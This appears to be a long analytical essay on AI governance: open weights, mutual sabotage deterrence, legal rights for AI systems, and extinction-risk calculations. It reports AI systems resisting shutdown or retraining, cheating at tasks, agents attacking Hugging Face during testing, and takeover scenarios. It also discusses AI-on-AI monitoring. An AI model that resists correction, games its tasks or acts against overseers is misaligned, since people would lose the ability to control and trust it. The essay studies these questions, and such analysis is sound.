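Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a better test case because he takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. Buterin argues that people who can defend themselves have less need for a powerful central protector. He also polled his Twitter followers, and most would rather delay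 advanced AI by ten years than let any one group monopolise it. His followers are hardly typical of the public, but their answers show that people can oppose a monopoly without wanting AI sooner.

In January 2025 Buterin suggested a way to pause AI without putting anyone in charge. Large AI computers would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep running. Permission would cover all of these computers or none, so nobody could stop only a rival's. He thought the world might use the system to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Fear of concentrated power therefore does not rule out a pause, though it affects who should be able to impose one.

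The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. Anyone who has a copy can remove the model's safeguards and keep using it. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

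Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about keeping options open supports this objection. A developer who holds back a model can still publish it next year, but can't take it back once it's published. The argument is less convincing as a case for permanent secrecy, because the people who control AI might use the delay to entrench themselves, which could also be irreversible.

Hendrycks and colleagues think people should spread a dangerous technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in biology and in attacks on power grids and water systems. A virus can spread before anyone develops a cure. Infrastructure often runs on old software that operators cannot update, sometimes because the equipment has to keep running or the software's maker has gone out of business.

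Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, is more optimistic about hacking. He argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that AI will make it much cheaper to fix bugs and will give hospitals and small firms the round-the-clock security staff they cannot afford now. Attackers may still benefit first if they adopt AI sooner.

These claims are partly about different software. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that products with frequent updates, such as web browsers, are easier to defend. Barak is also less sure that defenders will have the advantage against biological weapons. He expects open models to keep improving, so he thinks restrictions on dangerous answers can only give people time to build better defences, such as early detection of viruses and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to use restrictions for this purpose.

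Barak's case for wide access does not depend on publishing model weights. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who considers using an American model for a secret operation. If the model only refused, the officer would lose nothing, but if the company detected the attempt, it could expose the whole plan. This deterrent works only while the model runs on the company's computers, because the company could not monitor a downloaded copy.

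Many people could use advanced AI through its developer without having their own copy. This would give them much of the benefit and let the developer watch for attacks, but the developer could also withdraw their access. Open weights would prevent that, so LeCun's fear of a few companies controlling AI is a better argument for open weights than a general wish to spread AI's benefits.

Open weights also affect the risk of AI takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one person might release a capable agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. But a world with many AI systems might be harder for any one of them to conquer, provided the others don't join it. Barak is fairly hopeful about this because current models' failures are usually related to their task. A model may cheat at its work, but it does not usually pretend to work while pursuing a secret goal, so one model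 can monitor another with little risk that they will conspire. He admits that this may change as models improve. The Hugging Face incident already fits his description poorly, since OpenAI's agents worked together against targets unrelated to their task.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both open release of the most dangerous models and a single American Manhattan Project for AI. They expect China to notice such a project by satellite and attack it rather than accept permanent American dominance. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify that they had stopped. They propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

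A state would start with spying. If it found a dangerous project, it could secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want states to explain these steps in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

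Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's argument against cheating, MAIM could restrain a government that doubts the danger of misalignment, as long as it believes its rivals would attack. Those rivals have reason to attack whether they expect the government to lose control of a superintelligence or to succeed and use the system to dominate them.

Such sabotage has precedents. Barnett and Scher mention the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But in those cases one side attacked a weaker or more isolated opponent, while MAIM has to work between two superpowers that can each strike back.

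*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence carries over to AI. Let *π* be the chance that a surprise nuclear attack destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of victory is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *π* is 10 per cent, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 910, so the attacker will probably wait. In a race to AGI, the paper argues, the winner would dominate the loser completely, so the loser could not retaliate and nothing would deter the leader. The loser would also suffer if the winner lost control of its system, so waiting is dangerous.

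MAIM is meant to supply the missing threat, which is that rivals could sabotage a project while it is still vulnerable, before anyone wins. Barnett and Scher conclude that MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it. Rivals may find it difficult to notice a project in time, or to stop it, if AI systems improve one another inside data centres that also run ordinary services.

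*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, because mutual threats would slow both sides. But it warns that developers might learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They think protecting AI companies from the most capable spies would be impractical and increase the danger of attack. Christiano, by contrast, wants companies to pause until they can protect their models from China.

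Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control would be "highly likely" if AI systems conducted AI research at full speed without human involvement. They reject a moratorium and a single project because of how they expect states to behave, not because they are less alarmed about AI than supporters of those proposals.

Barak describes how secrecy could lead to war. In his scenario, terrorists carry out an attack with AI, and the American government responds by reserving the best models for AI research and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret project. Each side hears rumours about the other, until one believes it is briefly ahead and strikes. Supporters of MAIM could answer that inspections and clear warnings would calm such fears. But if those failed, a state that had prepared to sabotage its rival would be well placed to start the war.

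### What separates the positions

Supporters of these structures could all accept Carlsmith's six premises. They would still disagree about whom else to fear, whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and whom to trust.

| Structure | Main actor feared | Who gains more from AI | Who has to behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Careless developers, rival states | Attackers | One government |
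| Several regulated projects | A small group in a company or government | Depends on the capability | Regulators and rival companies |
| Open weights | Whoever controls access to AI | Defenders | Nearly everyone with enough computing power |
| Mutual sabotage | A rival state | Attackers | The governments of the great powers |

Studying one capability at a time can partly settle the disagreement about attack and defence. Developers might then publish a model that is good at repairing software and withhold one that is good at designing viruses. But a single model may have both skills, and a developer who publishes it cannot withhold one of them.

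How far to trust governments is harder to settle. Bostrom argues that a well-designed surveillance system built in calm times might make tyranny less likely, because a frightened government would otherwise build a worse system in a crisis. But a later government could abuse the well-designed system too. Barak worries that courts and legislatures are adopting AI much more slowly than the executive branch and may become unable to restrain that branch. He wants courts, legislatures and the press to have strong AI systems of their own.

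Distrust of government seems to favour having several projects, but those projects also need a government to keep them from racing recklessly and to help protect their models from theft. Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen structure is a good or bad version of its kind. It also expects good versions of both to be possible in much the same circumstances, because both depend on the American government doing its job well.

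## Legal rights for AI systems as a safety measure

People who fear power-seeking AI usually want to limit what AI systems can do or who controls them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein accept the danger but would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They argue that humans and misaligned AI systems will otherwise have good reason to attack each other, and that these rights would give both sides more to gain from peace than from war.

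They do not offer this as a reason to build such systems. They write that a law against creating them might be wise if it were feasible, but that it faces political and strategic barriers. They therefore ask what to do if the systems are built anyway. Someone could campaign for a halt and still want these rights as a fallback.

### Why each side would attack

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are very roughly as capable as humans. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. A system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the developer than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the developer will want to switch off or retrain the less aligned system. Either would stop that system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist.

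If an AI system resists a company's attempt to shut it down, the courts, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side, so the system has to contend with humanity in general. The company benefits from the shutdown, but everyone shares the danger of retaliation. Each side also has reason to make its attack decisive, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The table illustrates this with their payoffs divided by 1,000.

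| | Humans stay peaceful | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays peaceful | 3 each | AI 0, humans 5 |
| AI attacks | AI 5, humans 0 | 1 each |

If humans stay peaceful, the AI gets a payoff of 3 by staying peaceful too and 5 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets 0 by staying peaceful and 1 by attacking. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of humans. So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both stayed peaceful.

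Salib and Goldstein acknowledge other ways to model the conflict, such as a game in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it is not evidence that a real conflict would be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why punishment and protection would not be enough

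Governments usually deter violence by threatening to punish it, but punishment can't make things worse for an AI system that already expects people to shut it down permanently.

Another option is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, such as by giving them a right not to be deleted, while still letting companies put them to work. Suppose this gives an obedient AI 1.5 and humans 3.5. The AI prefers to obey because fighting would give it only 1, and humans prefer to use the AI because leaving it alone would give them only 3, so neither side wants a war.

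This works only because there are 5 units to divide. The AI must get more than 1 and humans more than 3, so the total has to be above 4. If attacking causes the attacker slightly greater losses and a successful attack brings only 3.999, no division satisfies both sides.

Humans also give something up whenever they honour such protections, so an AI has reason to expect that humans will eventually withdraw them. It will fear this more if AI systems are growing stronger, because humans might prefer to strike while they are still the stronger side.

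### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary business contracts. They reject a contract in which an AI promises not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI overthrew humanity. Under a business contract, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and could sue if the buyer took the vaccine and withheld the computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned. The right to sue over deliberate harm would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

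Trade creates new wealth, unlike protections, which divide existing wealth. Suppose enforceable trade raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5, so neither side gains by attacking first. In Carlsmith's condition for a takeover attempt, trade raises *B*, the value of the best harmless plan.

Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If the AI thinks humans will stay peaceful with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 6*q* from peace and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) from attacking. Peace is better for the AI only when *q* is above one half. If trade raised the value of mutual peace from 6 to 10, *q* would only need to be above one sixth.

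Trust therefore matters, and Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. Companies could keep everything that weak AI systems produce, so giving up some of it before the systems pose any threat would be a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate.

In the paper's model, each side gains 3 from a trade and would gain 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while a war ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from an attack.

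Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (giving later gains less weight) and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. This is too optimistic, because if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that trading will end, even an endless series of trades has an expected value of only 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but both sides have to expect trade to last a long time.

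A predictable end to trade would be worse, because each side would do better to attack just before the last exchange, and anyone who foresaw this would attack earlier still. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace emerges in their model only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group could easily get rid of the other. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) begins instead with examples of the strong preying on the weak, such as Viking raids and feudal lords who extracted tribute from serfs.

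### What the argument assumes about AI systems and courts

The case for rights needs four background premises:

- AI systems respond to incentives.
- They have goals that trade can serve.
- They are not overwhelmingly stronger than humans.
- Courts can bind both sides.

The threat model already supplies much of the premise about incentives, because it concerns systems that plan, but it does not establish the others.

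Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It can always use more computing power, so it always has something to buy. An AI that wanted to stop humans from ever building a rival could not buy that outcome. Boaz Barak thinks today's models typically cheat only to get a better score on their current task, and an agent like that may have no use for money.

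The premise about strength is the easiest to test in the illustration. If an AI could win with few losses and gain 9 by attacking, it would prefer war to the 6 it gets from trade, and humans who foresaw this would attack too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches the more general result that conflict is the only equilibrium if confrontation is worth at least as much to the AI as peace. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think takeover would be easy, expect a system like this. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would be useless against it and say that humans would die whether or not it had them.

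Courts have to restrain companies as well as AI systems. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview with Daniel Filan, Salib pointed out that if OpenAI's chief executive took all the cryptocurrency in a future model's wallet, the law would treat the money as already his. Filan suggested that reputation might keep people honest without courts. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that complex economies need law as a backstop.

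It is harder to see how courts would restrain a powerful AI. They could fine it or cancel its contracts only while governments could enforce the courts' decisions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* assumes that no one could enforce such decisions against a superintelligence. It discusses other reasons a superintelligence might trade with people rather than steal from them, drawing on research about when the strong treat the weak well. One such case is when the strong have a stable, long-term interest in what the weak produce.

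### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Humans currently own all the computers, so an AI would have a reason to trade with them even if human labour were worthless. That reason would disappear once the AI had bought what it wanted. For peace to last, humans must keep producing something that AI systems value.

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI becomes better than humans at every job, as many people expect, humans may still have a comparative advantage at some tasks, meaning that they give up less than an AI would by doing them. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, the AI that searches for primes might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can spend all its computing power on mathematics.

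The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of specialised chips, hiring people is attractive because they do not need those chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also explains only why an AI would hire people for work it could do itself, not why it would trade with them when it could take their land and power stations. To prefer trade, the AI must also expect to lose a lot from war. Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to maintain this deterrent, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. They also suggest laws to stop AI systems from improving at certain jobs that humans do better. Such laws would prolong trade, but people would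 lose some of the benefits of more capable AI.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason for AI systems to keep the peace with humans even if they do not need human labour. AI systems that own property will need secure property rights, so they may hesitate to rob humans in case they are robbed next. *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their own weights and computing resources, likewise argues that they would value a legal order that protects them from one another.

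The argument for legal rights is more plausible if there are many AI systems with different goals. Salib and Goldstein think the first human-level system might effectively be a single actor, because millions of copies could share one goal and coordinate. Even rival systems might agree to take property only from humans, much as European colonists often kept secure property rights among themselves while taking other people's land.

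### Whether rights would make AI systems more dangerous

An AI that can earn and save money could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that this matters only for systems of intermediate power. They argue that systems too weak to threaten humanity will stay weak, and that overwhelmingly powerful ones do not need rights. In their model, war with the systems in between is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights postpone it.

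They concede that a postponed war might be much harder to win. Suppose humans have an even chance of winning a war now but no chance once AI systems have used their rights to grow strong. If war is certain without rights, granting rights lowers the risk of defeat as long as the chance of a later war is below 50 per cent. If war without rights is only 20 per cent likely, the chance of a later war has to be below 10 per cent. The reply is therefore much less persuasive to someone who doubts that withholding rights would lead to war.

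To keep AI systems from becoming too powerful, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The duties would forbid AI systems to improve their own capabilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and would require them to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had harmed nobody yet. These rules require regulators who can detect violations by systems as clever as they are.

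People might also find it hard to withdraw rights once AI systems were part of everyday life. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite against AI systems that had tried to seize power or caused immense harm. They may be right about a failed uprising, but David Krueger worries that people could lose influence gradually, without any single event to unite them.

Critics also fear that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already weigh conflicting rights, and that a government could still switch off an AI with rights by following a fair procedure. A dangerous system might act faster than any court, so officials would probably need the power to switch it off first and hold a hearing afterwards. Salib and Goldstein think even an unreliable off-switch would be useful, because it would make attacking humans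 riskier for an AI.

### Responsibility, and rights for AI systems' own sake

In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI experts at the Vatican that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility". Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he feared victims would have to confront "a faceless entity".

Salib and Goldstein welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but think such laws will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. An AI with property could pay damages, and courts could bar it from certain kinds of business, just as a dishonest lawyer can be disbarred. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly treats personhood as a set of obligations that society can attach to an identifiable AI, so victims would have someone to hold responsible.

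That helps victims only if the AI has enough money to pay them. A company could hand its riskiest work to an AI that owned almost nothing. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well, and nothing in Salib and Goldstein's game rules that out. But a company that is liable for whatever its AI does will want the power to retrain it or shut it down, a power the proposal is meant to limit. The Pope's objection is therefore harder to answer for an AI that acts independently than for one that a company still controls.

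The Pope also said that AI systems do not feel joy or pain. If he is right, that counts against giving them rights for their own sake, but not against Salib and Goldstein's safety argument, which depends only on how AI systems behave. Corporations can own property and sue, though they feel nothing either.

People who propose legal rights for AI systems as a safety measure prefer to avoid the question of what those systems deserve. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be able to feel pleasure or pain to matter morally or whether consciousness is enough, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Factory farming also suggests that people seldom grant costly protections to other beings just because those beings can suffer.

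Arguments from human safety and arguments from AI systems' moral standing can recommend different rights. To protect people, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also be willing to cancel the rights they do grant if these stopped protecting people. Someone who thought AI systems had moral standing might find both positions unjust, while someone who saw them as mere tools could accept the whole proposal.

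## Calculations of how much extinction risk is worth accepting

Most people who propose limits on AI want to make a takeover less likely. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have instead asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's possible benefits. Their calculations let us hold the risk fixed and change only what people care about.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they can expect to live another *T* years without superintelligence, or *S* years if it goes well, and there is a chance *p* that it kills everyone at once. Launching it gives them (1 − *p*)*S* years on average, which is more than *T* when

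*p* < 1 − *T*/*S*.

If *T* is 40 and *S* is 1,000, the gamble lengthens expected life at any risk below 96 per cent. Bostrom uses 1,400 years for *S*, which raises the limit to 97 per cent. His 40 years for *T* is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. He gets 1,400 by assuming that superintelligence would cure ageing, so everyone's yearly risk of death would be about 0.07 per cent, the same as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country.

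Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will die before long. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which others have used.

The limit is so high only because *S* is so large. If superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. *S* is an average over everyone. A commenter under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and the limit would fall to about 1 in 80,000. Medical progress without superintelligence would also lower the limit, to 71 per cent if it raised *T* to 400 years.

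The formula also assumes that a bad outcome means death, although a takeover might leave people alive. Let *p* now be the chance of takeover, and let *V* be what life after it is worth, measured in years of good life. The gamble is worthwhile when

*p* < (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *V*).

If people lived out their normal 40 years just as happily under AI rule, *V* would equal *T* and the limit would be 100 per cent. If takeover caused enough misery to cancel out 1,400 good years, the limit would fall to 49 per cent. Someone like Christiano, who considers the loss of self-determination terrible even for survivors, would set *V* well below *T*.

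### How long to wait

A high tolerable risk is not by itself a reason to launch soon, because the break-even formula compares only launching now with never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer.

Suppose the extinction risk from launching AI is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, people also have a 2.5 per cent chance a year of dying from other causes. Launching now gives someone a 50 per cent chance of a very long life. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch to 55 per cent, which gives the person about a 54 per cent chance of a very long life after allowing for the chance of dying first. If the initial risk is only 5 per cent, waiting a year lowers the person's chance of a very long life from 95 per cent to about 93 per cent.

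More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is about 19 per cent when the risk falls by a tenth a year. The table shows how long people should wait in this model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
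|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years in place of 31, an error that a commenter found.)

A greater risk usually justifies a longer wait, but if waiting makes the system no safer, launching at once is best under these calculations even at a 95 per cent risk. Amodei's case for a slowdown likewise depends on researchers using the extra time well. The results also support haste less than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50 per cent, and expects safety work to cut the risk by a tenth a year, should want a delay of more than nine years, far longer than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

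Values can change the answer just as much. In each row below, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year.

| What people care about | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None |
| Each later year counts 3% less than the one before | 29 years |
| The same, but life after superintelligence is twice as good | None |
| The same, but extra years add less and less to a long life | 4.4 years |

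Discounting later years favours waiting to launch superintelligence in these calculations, because it shrinks the benefit of living for centuries much more than the harm of dying soon. But if life after superintelligence would be much better, people who discount later years also want it to start sooner, which favours an early launch.

Bostrom's basic model exaggerates the harm from a short delay. It assumes an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, people should wait roughly a decade rather than eight months.

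Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 5 per cent a year before AGI arrives, 70 per cent a year for the first few months afterwards, and 25 per cent a year for the year after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up AGI development, the best policy in the model would be to build AGI immediately and then pause.

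This advice assumes that developers can keep a finished AGI contained while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a system may be dangerous before anyone decides to launch it. Christiano's worry that a rival could steal the finished system is also greatest at this stage.

Bostrom does not claim that his models support any particular policy. He lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause would end by itself when a competitor catches up. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The slogan encourages that reading, but under the models, many people who think the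 risk is high should favor years of delay.

### Wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models how much extinction risk people should accept from AI when the main benefit is economic growth. The answer depends on γ (gamma), a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds as much as all later doublings combined, so even infinite consumption brings only limited well-being.

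In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, which is about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. But as people get richer, the value of a year of life rises faster than their consumption, and under the model they should stop running advanced AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

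When γ is 1, people in Jones's model would run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer and accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should not start at all, because the harm would be worth 12 per cent of consumption. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

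In his second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start, and AI may also lengthen life. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
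| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does, even infinite wealth. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones notes that they are "in the same units" as the risk of dying. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so the break-even formula would allow a risk of 50 per cent. Jones's cut-offs are lower mainly because he discounts the future.

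Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5 per cent is very close to the cut-off for 10 per cent growth when γ is 2. His later figure of more than 10 per cent is too high for someone who expects AI only to make people richer, but might be acceptable to someone who expects it to double their lifespan. These two people could agree about the danger and about how to value money and life, and still disagree about whether to accept the risk because they expect different benefits.

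Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, which Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) added. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, listed a new paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk. His earlier figures suggest that the amount could be large. In those figures, the life of a 40-year-old American is worth about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth roughly $100,000 to that person, or two and a half years of consumption.

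### Counting future people

Bostrom's paper adopts a person-affecting view, on which only effects on particular people matter. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, explains such views by asking whether any particular person could object to an act out of self-interest. A drowning stranger could object to a passer-by who did nothing, but people who never exist cannot object to anything. On such a view, extinction is terrible for the billions who die, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

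Many people who fear AI reject this view. If later generations matter as much as present ones, the deaths of people now alive are a much weaker reason to hurry, because humanity continues without them. The main danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this danger with the risk of an unsafe launch. Humanity is most likely to survive if people wait until another year's delay would increase the risk from other dangers by at least as much as it reduces the risk from launching AI.

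Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that safety work again cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year.

| Starting risk from AI | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

Two people could therefore agree that the risk is 5 per cent and that research will reduce it, yet the one who counts future people would wait 16 years and the other would launch today. But if other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, both would launch at once.

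In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future could contain so many lives. In the comments on his new paper, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, this assumption lengthened the best wait from 8 months to 11 years.

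Another commenter, who favours faster AI development, replied that most people care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants. He also objected that if 10²³ possible future people count equally, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing. This is a reasonable objection to equal weight, but the 10 per cent example works even if future people get much less weight than that. A calculation that counts only the living should also include the wish many of them have for humanity to survive them, which a tally of life-years leaves out.

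Jones found that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening life, discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises that cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation benefits too. The second calculation assumes that longer lives make the population grow faster indefinitely. Without this effect, Jones finds that a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to double everyone's lifespan. These figures compare using AI now with never using it. If people could wait a few decades for a safer system, later generations would get nearly all the same benefit at much less risk.

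### Who may take the gamble

A surgeon needs a patient's permission, even for an operation that would probably lengthen their life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves this out, and that a utilitarian planner seems to decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can inform the choice no matter who should make it. That is true, but such an analysis does not give a company permission to launch. Even if the gamble is good for everyone on average, people who have not agreed to it can object that nobody had the right to take it for them.

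People would also disagree about when to launch. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, then in Bostrom's basic model someone who expects to live 8 more years should want to launch at once, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts, and points out that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. Some old people might still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake.

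If launching an AI required everyone's agreement, a single person could block it forever. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who will die before any cure arrives. A commenter who favours acceleration compared a government that holds back AI to someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. Another replied that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure does not harm the patients who die without it.

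A ban is more like the gunman than the retiring scientist, because it stops people who are willing to help. But the surgeon in that example endangers only the patient, while a developer of superintelligence endangers everyone. Governments routinely forbid people to impose much smaller risks on others, even when the activity has benefits. The objection about consent is therefore a good reason to require that governments answerable to the people at risk make the decision. It does not settle which date they should choose, and one country's government could not consent on behalf of the others.

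### If human control is not the goal

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher), goes further than Bostrom or Jones. He accepts that faster progress may noticeably increase the risk of catastrophe, but thinks the benefits can often outweigh that risk. He is also largely comfortable with human disempowerment, since he sees no solid moral reason to prefer that humans stay in control and regards the preference as arbitrary favouritism towards our own species. His company's work gives him a financial interest in faster AI, but his moral argument doesn't depend on that interest.

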